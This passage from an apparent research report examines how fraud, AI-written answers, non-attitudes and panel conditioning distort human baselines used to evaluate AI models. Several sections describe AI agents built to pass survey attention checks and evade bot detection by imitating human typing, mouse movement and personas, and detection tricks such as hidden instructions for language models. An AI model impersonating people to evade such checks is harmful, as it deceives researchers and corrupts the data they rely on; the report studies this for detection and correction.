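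Weighting can repair some of this if the pollster calculates the weights after the exclusions. Pew Research Center did so when it compared three ways of screening out problematic opt-in respondents, weighting each screened sample and the full sample separately. But when a group loses many members, those who remain need larger weights, and any impostors among them get larger weights too. Sen and Lahiri warn that simply removing bogus respondents may make matters worse. Evaluators should fix their exclusion rules before they see any model's score, and report the results with and without the excluded people. Otherwise they can try several cut-offs and keep the one that suits their model, even unintentionally.

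### AI agents that pass the checks

Attention checks are designed to catch human lapses, which an AI agent (a language model that operates a browser or other software by itself) can avoid. Westwood (2025) built an agent to show this in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, using OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, and a prompt of about 500 words. The agent received a description of the person it would play and kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. It could also imitate human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

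Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the agent passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for nearly all humans, such as reciting the US Constitution. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent always typed 17.

To save time in these tests, Westwood mostly generated the answers without the part of the system that imitates typing and mouse movements. The pass rate is therefore based on the agent's answers and doesn't show that it could avoid detection on a live platform. He also didn't compare its answers with those of a large human sample. The agent knew 75% of US state capitals, for example, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

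Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) press both points in *Reply to Westwood*. One of the researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with answers, agents that complete a survey after someone gives them a link, and agents that remain in a panel undetected. In their view, Westwood demonstrated the second and implied the third, which would require an agent to build up a credible account history. They also object that he withheld his code. According to his paper, he published the analysis code and withheld only the scripts that submit answers to a survey platform. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

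The two sides also disagree about how profitable fraud is. Westwood estimates that completing a survey with AI costs about 5 cents, against a typical payment of $1.50. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, replies in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that fraud is profitable only on a large scale, and that well-run platforms allow one account per person, limit how many surveys each person can take and ban anyone they catch.

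### How common are agents?

Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents recruited under 13 conditions from 10 platforms. An automated check of each respondent's software environment flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of language models. Human answers were better on panels that recruit and manage their own members than on marketplaces that pass on respondents from other companies, and this difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help.

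In a pilot, the check identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). With so few cases, the true error rates could be as high as about 2.4%. The pilot used only five kinds of agent, one of them built by Prolific. A criminal's agent might behave differently.

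Prolific has a stake in these results. It funded the study, employs two of its authors, including Gordon, and made the detection tool. It also runs a panel, so both main findings help its business. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate, and that nobody outside the company can verify the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool with other researchers. The study used only participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the number of bots.

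Zhang and colleagues provide a check from outside the company. They tested 211 people in person, along with commercial and purpose-built agents, and kept the five tests that few people but many agents failed. These included checking for unnatural typing patterns and hiding instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read but a person can't see. They then collected between 76 and 205 responses from each of seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one test.

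| Source | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These rates are much higher than those in Prolific's study, but they don't measure quite the same thing. A person who pastes in an answer from a website or a chatbot can fail the typing test, so some of the failures probably came from people. In both studies, MTurk's rate was far above the rest and Prolific's was near the bottom, not significantly different from the rate among people surveyed in person. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many older ratings datasets come from it.

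Agents could also have escaped Zhang and colleagues' tests. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that was never caught, though it took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The six agents whose designers didn't know the tests failed every time. Evaluators should therefore vary their checks and keep them secret until they have collected the data.

Unusual data alone don't prove that a machine produced them. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported that several of their 39 Prolific participants had reaction times that looked like a bot's. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that unusual reaction times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers were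 insufficient, but maintained that agents remain a danger to such studies.

### People who use AI for part of the work

It is much more common for a real person to take the survey and have a chatbot help with some of it. Estimates of how many do so vary with the method:

- In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. A summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that about a quarter did so sometimes and under 10% very often. The researchers had promised the roughly 800 Prolific participants that admitting it would not affect their access to future studies.
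- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 with the text they submitted. About 9% had handed in answers they couldn't have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them.
- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They also cite a crowdwork study in which up to 24% used a language model after the researchers had asked them not to.

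The 34% is the share of people who have ever done this, while the 9% is the share caught doing it in particular studies. The 45% probably overestimates AI use, because people also copy text for other reasons. None of these figures measures what share of the answers in a typical ratings dataset came from AI. That share is probably lower for items that need one click, since asking a chatbot takes longer than guessing. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), text-rich tasks are the most exposed. Participants in the CoVal project did this kind of task when they wrote their own criteria for a good chatbot reply.

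Rilla and colleagues took several precautions in their main study, including blocking copying and pasting and adding a question with a hidden instruction for language models to mention hazelnuts. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% mentioned hazelnuts. Yet a few participants who passed these checks gave identical nonsensical answers. Precautions can also exclude people. Some blind people's screen readers read hidden text aloud, and Westwood warns that harder puzzles would filter out people with less education and non-native speakers. Asking people to speak their answers makes cheating harder but changes the survey mode.

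### Why AI-written answers flatter models

Random answers pull a baseline towards an even split, while AI-written answers pull it towards whatever the AI says. If a share a of the answers comes from a chatbot that says yes with probability m, and a share p of people would say yes, then

baseline = (1 − a) × p + a × m

gap between chatbot and baseline = (1 − a) × |m − p|

If a fifth of the answers in a human baseline come from the chatbot being evaluated, a true gap of 20 points between it and humans appears as 16. Openly simulated respondents have the same effect, but the evaluator knows how many there are and can remove them. Hidden AI answers mainly favor the chatbots that respondents use most and models that answer like them.

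AI-written ratings can even make a model seem to agree with people as well as people agree with one another, which evaluators often treat as the standard to reach. Suppose two human raters agree on 70% of items, and a chatbot agrees with a human rater on 60%. Now 20% of the ratings are secretly copied from that chatbot, which always gives the same answer to the same item:

| | All ratings from people | 20% copied from the chatbot |
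|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 70% | 68% |
| Chatbot and a rater agree | 60% | 68% |

The chatbot is now compared with its own ratings on a fifth of the items, which raises its score to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68%. Agreement between raters falls slightly, because a person's rating is now often compared with a copied one. The evaluator would conclude that the chatbot is as good as another human rater, when it is 10 points worse.

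AI-written answers can also change the shape of a distribution. Rilla and colleagues note that these answers tend to vary less than people's. In one of Westwood's tests, less than 1% of his agent's answers were neutral on whether the US should attack a non-democracy, compared with about 23% of people's answers in an earlier study. If such agents made up a fifth of a baseline, the neutral share would fall from about 23% to under 19%, and a model that rarely takes a neutral position would seem more human than it is.

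On skill tests, the bias usually goes the other way. In the keystroke study, participants who had outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. If they are 9% of the sample, they raise the human average by up to 0.14 standard deviations, which makes a model look weaker. People with AI help are sometimes the right comparison, for instance when an evaluator wants to know what a company's staff can do with their usual tools, but ratings from a chatbot can't serve as an independent check on a chatbot. Evaluators who want AI-assisted answers have to allow AI for everyone and report that they did.

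Zhang and colleagues' data give some idea of how much screening can improve online survey data. They asked everyone how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After they removed the MTurk respondents who had failed their tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person one. An evaluator could make a similar comparison by having a small supervised group rate some of the same items as the online raters. If the online ratings are closer to popular chatbots' ratings than the supervised ones are, AI help is a likely reason, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

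Without such a group, an evaluator can still calculate how much a given level of contamination would matter. In the worst case, the AI-written answers all come from the model being judged, and the true gap is the measured gap divided by 1 − a, where a is the share of AI-written answers. If the model appears to be 10 points from the public and 9% of the answers are its own, the true gap is 11 points. If 34% are its own, the true gap is 15 points.

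## Do people hold the opinions that evaluators ask about?

An attentive person who answers every question without help may still have no opinion to report. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but a third of them gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). When Bishop's team explicitly offered "no opinion" as an option, the share fell to about one in ten.

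### Why the same person gives different answers

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who holds no opinion. The idea comes from Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed a study in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when guessing would have produced 10 in 20. People's first and second answers predicted their third equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answer would have been the better predictor.

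Converse concluded that some people held a firm opinion and never changed it, while the rest answered as if they were flipping a coin. This description fitted the answers to the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing, almost perfectly. Fewer than 20% of people seemed to have a real opinion on it. The description fitted the answers to the other questions less well.

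If a share c of people have firm opinions and everyone else flips a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is c + (1 − c)/2. If 13 in 20 people, or 65%, repeat their answer, c is 30%. If 80% of those with firm opinions say yes, the poll will show 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59% saying yes. The arithmetic is the same as for careless answers, but careless respondents have opinions that the survey missed, while most of the public in this example has none.

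Others explained the unstable answers differently. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's attitudes are stable and that vague questions make their answers vary. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, proposed that people hold partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind, an account Zaller developed in a 1992 book. Someone who believes both that the rich don't deserve their wealth and that people on welfare should work could support a guaranteed income in May and oppose it in June without having learned anything new.

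Zaller and Feldman interviewed 457 Americans by phone about three policies, and 360 of them again a month later. They asked half to say what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half to do so after. Those who commented before answering made about four relevant comments per issue, and even the least informed usually made one or two. About 40% of people made comments on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two thirds did over the two interviews. These people were evidently not answering at random about issues that meant nothing to them, although they may have cared little about points they raised because an interviewer had asked.

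The two accounts are hard to tell apart from repeated answers. Suppose nobody flips a coin, but everyone leans one way and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. Then 65% of people will give the same answer twice and 47.5% will give it three times, exactly as in Converse's mixture. But an evaluator would draw different conclusions from a poll that shows 59% yes:

| | Who has an opinion | Share of them on the yes side |
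|---|---|---|
| Firm opinions and coin flips | 30% of the public | 80% |
| Everyone leans one way | Everyone | 66% |

So an evaluator has to choose between these explanations before correcting a baseline for unstable answers. The right choice probably varies by topic. Converse found much more stable answers among people who had brought up an issue unprompted. Zaller later acknowledged that his book had left out some attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people with a strong interest in a particular issue.

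### What happens when evaluators drop "don't know"

Evaluators often remove "don't know" and similar answers, then rescale the rest to add up to 100%. Chapala and colleagues did this in their study of social desirability bias, removing between 0.3% and 13.7% of the human respondents, depending on the question. In Bishop's experiment, it would have removed two thirds of the sample. The baseline would then have contained only opinions about a law that didn't exist, so a model that correctly said there was no such law would have had no human answer to match.

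Suppose 42% of people say yes, 28% say no and 30% say they don't know. Dropping the "don't know" answers and rescaling the rest gives 60% yes and 40% no. A poll with 6% yes, 4% no and 90% "don't know" gives the same baseline, so a model would get the same score whether most people had an opinion or few did.

Even as an estimate of which way people lean, the 60% is right only if those who said "don't know" lean the same way as everyone else:

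| If the 30% had to choose | Share of the public saying yes |
|---|---|
| They would split like everyone else | 60% |
| They would split evenly | 57% |
| Two thirds of them would say no | 52% |

The last row may be realistic on sensitive topics. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, analysed a 1992 US election survey and concluded that some opponents of government efforts to integrate schools had answered "don't know" to hide their views, so the survey overstated support for those efforts. Berinsky inferred these people's views from a statistical model.

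Dropping "don't know" answers also changes who is in the baseline. *The Psychology of Public Opinion* reports that Americans with more education or political knowledge express opinions on more issues. If 5% of graduates and 25% of other people say "don't know", removing them raises the graduates' share of the sample from 40% to 46%. The usual survey weights don't correct this, because pollsters calculate them once for the whole questionnaire. The pattern reversed for fictitious and very obscure laws, where better-educated people were more likely to decline to answer, so the evaluator can't assume the shift always favours the same group.

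It is better to report the "don't know" share separately, as Santurkar and colleagues did with refusals. But evaluators should be careful about comparing it with how often a model declines to answer. A person who says "don't know" may have no opinion, while a model may decline because its developer trained it to stay out of politics.

### Unstable ratings in two alignment datasets

Developers use people's ratings to train models as well as to judge them. The most direct example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have spent years improving how they combine ratings without first checking whether the ratings express preferences at all.

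The researchers searched two datasets for people who had given different scores to similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts whose numbers were similar enough. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

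| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (1 is the maximum) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |

Many of these differences may be reasonable. The researchers matched PRISM pairs on the prompt, but people were scoring the reply, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons came from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt was about how a school records grades and the second was about what personal details it keeps. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, which makes sense. In the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons.

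The similarity cut-off made little difference. In a separate check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs, 54 to 55% were inconsistent at every cut-off from 0.6 to 1. But that is almost three times the 19.9% in the main analysis, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal.

The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

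| Classification | Cases | One person's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly response to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference, put together on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
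| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a remark condemning leaders of insurrections: 63 and 85 |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases, not of all ratings, because the researchers left out repeats that people had scored consistently. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content. The category therefore includes all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk and seven of the eight with factual questions, but none of the four about values. The study thus provides little evidence that people lack opinions on contested moral questions, which matter most for judging alignment.

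PluriHarms has better evidence that wording affects people's judgements of harm. Two of its prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to increase a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One person gave the first prompt a rating of 100 and the second a 0. The average rating also fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the difference wasn't limited to a few erratic people.

Inattention could explain many of the inconsistencies. A person who clicks without reading might rate "Hello" 10 one day and 100 the next. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, but they give no figures for this. Passing an attention check is also weak evidence of attention, since most of the bogus respondents in Pew's study passed one.

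### Strong and slight preferences after three days

A planned retest shows better how stable ratings are, because it includes the repeats where people gave the same answer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

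| Original choice | Preferred the same reply again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Overall | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People who changed their answer didn't always reverse it, because they could also choose "about the same". One would expect the gap between strong and slight preferences, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error, even if each judgement is treated as independent. With ten people, it could easily be due to chance.

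The researchers then tested their models only on the 291 of 821 usable judgements that expressed a strong preference. This makes it clearer whether a model has made a mistake, but an evaluator who did the same would make the public seem more decided than it is. If most people find two replies about equally good, a model that strongly favours one of them is wrong, and a test limited to strong preferences may miss that error.

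### One truth or one for each rater?

A person who changes an answer and two people who disagree can produce the same spread of ratings. Chew and colleagues separate the possible causes with a measurement model:

rating = item's true value + item difficulty + rater's tendency + momentary noise

Suppose a post's true harmfulness is 60 out of 100. Its threat is disguised as a joke, which lowers everyone's rating by 10 points. One rater is generally strict, which adds 8 points, but is tired today and misses a detail, which takes off 5. Their rating is 60 − 10 + 8 − 5 = 53. Asking the same rater again on other days would average out the 5 points. Asking many raters would also average out the 8, provided the group isn't strict on the whole. Neither would remove the 10 points, because everybody misses the threat. Correcting that error takes clearer instructions or more context. For yes-or-no labels,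 the same sum determines the probability of a correct label.

The model so far assumes that each post has one true value. The alternative is to give each rater a separate true value for each post, equal to the shared value plus a personal difference. A post containing a threat might be a 60 for most people and an 85 for someone who has received similar threats. This difference is specific to the post, unlike strictness, which raises a person's ratings of every post.

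Chew and colleagues have raters judge one another's labels to find out which version fits a task. They used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs in which four people had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The researchers then estimated how much the chance of accepting a label depended on the item, the label's writer, the judge, and the particular combination of writer and judge.

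If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from the items, since some are hard for everyone. If people have their own truths, more should come from the writers and from the combinations, as people who understand an item in the same way accept each other's labels. The estimated variances were:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Combination of writer and judge | 0.23 |
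| Writer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but the result is mixed by their own test because the items account for far more variation than the writers and combinations together. The judge accounts for the most variation, but this mostly reflects how willing each person was to accept anyone's label. These estimates are also very uncertain because they come from only four people.

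Another of their results supports individual truths more clearly. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that people later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, since the researchers used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items, but the finding about people's own labels is harder to explain as error.

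An evaluator who finds one shared truth can combine the ratings into a single label and spend money on clarifying difficult items. If there are individual truths instead, the evaluator should keep the whole distribution of ratings. In both cases, some disagreement will remain even among careful experts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this disagreement as a limit on how closely a model can be expected to match human labels.

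### When "helpful" means different things

Raters can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" to show how it can fail. One rater may take it to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Suppose two equally large groups read the word in these two ways and score two replies to a grieving user:

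| | Reply listing counselling services | Reply offering sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Group that reads "helpful" as informative | 80 | 40 |
| Group that reads "helpful" as supportive | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

The groups seem to disagree completely, and the replies look equally good on average. But everyone might agree that the first reply is more informative and the second more supportive. Everyone may also give the same scores a week later, so a retest would make the ratings look excellent. The measurement model can't reveal the problem either, because each person's reading of "helpful" would look like an individual truth.

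Evaluators can ask separately how informative and how supportive each reply is, or interview a few raters about what they took the word to mean. With enough data, they can also test for differential item functioning by matching people from different groups who rate other items similarly and checking whether the groups still differ on this one. If a gap disappears once the question is specific, the original wording probably caused it. Any gap that remains is more likely to be a difference in values, which the baseline should preserve.

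### What the corrections can do

Repeating some items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to judge individuals reliably. If someone is consistent 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the observed figure could easily be 65 or 95%. Repeats are more useful for measuring how stable the ratings are overall and for finding items that almost nobody rates consistently.

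A "don't know" option stops many people from inventing opinions, as Bishop's experiment showed, but it also lets people avoid stating an unpopular view or thinking about a difficult question. Evaluators can ask people who choose it which way they lean, and report those answers separately.

Giving people information and time to think before they answer might produce steadier opinions. Zaller and Feldman's respondents changed their answers less than people usually do in such studies. The researchers attribute this to the discussion of each issue and the short gap between interviews, but they had no comparison group that answered without discussion. Even if deliberation works, it changes what the baseline describes. People who have read a briefing on AI companions and discussed it for an hour no longer represent the public, most of whom have done neither. Their answers may be a better guide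 to how a chatbot should behave, but not to whether it shares the public's current views. Whoever writes the briefing also has some influence over the result.

Removing inconsistent raters is risky. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's scores. They report that removing the most inconsistent people flipped the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, which drew five people per prompt, labels flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Panels this small can produce flips by chance. If 60% of people consider a prompt harmful, a majority of five random raters will call it harmless about a third of the time.

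Careful judgement can also score as inconsistency on this measure. A person who rates every prompt about weapons close to 100 will seem very consistent, while one who distinguishes a history question from a request for bomb-making instructions will seem less so. This may partly explain why the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full gap as the effect of filtering.

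That is still enough to make a model that matched the whole group look too lenient. If the people removed sincerely believed most of the prompts were harmless, the filter would have excluded a point of view along with the noise. Checking the sample's demographics wouldn't reveal this, and weighting on them wouldn't restore the missing views, because age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

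## Do answers change with repeated surveys and with time?

Taking earlier surveys can also change people's behaviour or answers, an effect called panel conditioning. If the effect is large, a panel that once matched the public gradually stops doing so. Many baselines rely on practised respondents. The human answers in OpinionQA, for example, come from Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members take about two surveys a month.

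Conditioning can change what panel members do, what they think or how they answer. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) cites a German employment panel whose unemployed members joined more government job programmes than comparable people outside it. Official records confirmed the rise. Surveys can also change people's opinions by making them consider an issue or look it up. Other people keep their habits and opinions but report them more candidly once they trust the pollster. Some learn shortcuts, such as answering "no" because "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Changes in behaviour and opinion make panel members less typical of the public. Candour makes their answers more accurate, while shortcuts make them less accurate.

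### Telling conditioning from dropout

Experienced members may also differ from new ones because of who has left. Suppose half of all recruits follow politics closely. If everyone in that half stays and half of the others leave, 67% of the remaining members follow politics closely, although nobody has changed their habits. Researchers can weight new and experienced members to the same population totals before comparing them, but this works only if the traits used for weighting explain who leaves.

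Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, found a way round this for the General Social Survey, which since 2006 has interviewed people up to three times, two years apart. The study compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 with those of 1,581 people who had just joined. It included only people who completed at least two interviews, so both groups had shown the same willingness to return. Answers to 35 of the 297 questions differed significantly, when chance alone would produce about 15. After a correction for running so many tests, 18 differences remained, including these:

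| Answer in 2008 | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Public assistance for Black Americans is about right | 43.6% | 53.5% |
| People have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 30.8% | 34.9% |

On 19 questions that were new in 2008, no difference remained significant after the correction, which suggests that the two groups were otherwise alike. But selecting the most significant of 297 differences tends to overstate how large those differences are, so a single interview probably changed opinion on public assistance by less than 10 points.

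Random assignment deals with dropout more directly, provided the extra surveys don't drive people away. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) reports an experiment by Pew, which asked its whole panel about news and politics in November 2019. Pew then randomly chose 1,000 members to get no more questions about news for 11 months, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys on the subject. In August 2020, 57% of the first group said they followed government and public affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of the second.

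Amaya and colleagues think the people with more practice probably answered more honestly, since people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. They acknowledge that fatigue could also explain the drop. Either way, an evaluator's baseline would move by 7 points. Pew checked official voting records, which showed no lasting rise in turnout after people joined the panel. It found only one harmful effect, on voter registration. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered, compared with 79 to 82% of earlier recruits, perhaps because political surveys remind people to register.

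Cornesse and colleagues ran a similar test in the German Internet Panel, which normally surveys its members every other month. In 2020, they invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to 16 additional weekly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic and left 799 on the usual schedule. Of 112 later comparisons between the two groups, 21 were significant, but only five remained so after corrections for multiple testing and demographics. Four of those five were on questions that mentioned COVID-19. People who had taken the weekly surveys felt 0.8 points less personally threatened on an 11-point scale but were more concerned about the virus in general.

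### Why the results differ

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found even less in its own AmeriSpeak panel. For *Panel Effects Exists* (2022), Pineau, Bilgen and colleagues gave 4,916 members the same survey twice, about a year apart. The average share of "don't know" answers barely changed (2.1% and 1.9%), and answers became neither more extreme nor more moderate. But on five of seven questions about knowledge and interest, people were more accurate or more interested the second time. The presentation describes this as an experiment but reports no comparison group that skipped the first survey, so a year of political news could also explain the rise. In *Panel Conditioning* (2023), Bilgen and Dutwin conclude that conditioning is not even a minor concern in panels like AmeriSpeak, which NORC runs for paying clients, except when researchers repeat knowledge questions.

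In the German GESIS Panel, experience most clearly affected how much effort people put into answering. *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups with different amounts of experience. The most experienced were 6 points more likely than the least experienced to speed through the questionnaire and refused sensitive questions more often, but they were no more likely to say "don't know" or to give the same answer down a list. An earlier poster on the same panel, *Panel Conditioning in a Mixed-Mode Probability Panel*, compared 3,273 experienced members with 1,447 new ones and found fewer "don't know" answers among the experienced. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) studied a non-probability panel and found that low-effort answering was common in every wave but did not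 increase.

Some of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers compared. The General Social Survey study compared first interviews with second ones. Everyone in Cornesse and colleagues' experiment had already received at least ten invitations, so any change that happens in the first few surveys would have affected both groups. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. The smaller group had 799 people, and the significance threshold had to be strict because there were so many tests. To be detected, an effect on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have needed to exceed about 6 percentage points. Two of the three shifts in opinion in the table above are about that size or smaller.

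The effect of conditioning also depends on topic and timing, and it seems strongest for knowledge questions and repeated topics. In one experiment that Cornesse and colleagues review, asking people about drunk driving and petty theft made them more likely to report such behaviour a month later, but not a year later. But another study found that asking about alcohol and drugs made people less likely to report using them, even after a year. Because even the direction of the effect varies, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for conditioning.

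### Practice, feedback and fatigue in rating work

Survey panels usually change the subject from one questionnaire to the next, but professional raters may judge hundreds of similar items in a row while a client tells them which judgements were wrong. Their work most resembles the weekly COVID-19 surveys, where conditioning did appear, though respondents to those surveys got no feedback.

Feedback can make a baseline look better while making it less representative of the public. Suppose the public would call 40% of a set of posts offensive, and new raters do the same. The client then teaches the raters a narrower definition, and they label only 30% offensive. Agreement among the raters, the usual measure of quality, rises, and a model that labels 30% offensive appears to match people perfectly. That is the right comparison if the client wants to know whether the model follows its policy,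 but the model's rate is still 10 percentage points below the public's.

There is little direct evidence on raters, and none of the studies below tests whether practice moves the judgments of people who rate chatbot replies away from public opinion. The closest is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again.

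| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Certainty, on a five-point scale | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, others | 2.45 | 2.51 |

The raters became faster and more confident, but they agreed with one another no more than before, after correcting for chance. They kept only about 65% of their original technique labels, though some of that is ordinary inconsistency. In the three-day retest of chatbot ratings described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices without such practice. Markiewicz and colleagues also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice wasn't the only thing that changed. They consider the later labels better, partly because models trained on them scored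 slightly higher. But the test labels came from the same raters after that session, so the models may have scored higher only because they learned the raters' new habits.

Fatigue is equally hard to isolate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Fatigue could explain this, but the later batches also coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students worked on them at different times. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, compared with 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The software hid their labels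 from one another, but students working at the same time might have talked.

Much larger but older data show no such decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations from Amazon's MTurk and found that workers' quality stayed very stable over long periods and could be predicted from their first five tasks. But stable quality doesn't rule out a shift in opinion, because a rater can work just as carefully while becoming harder to offend.

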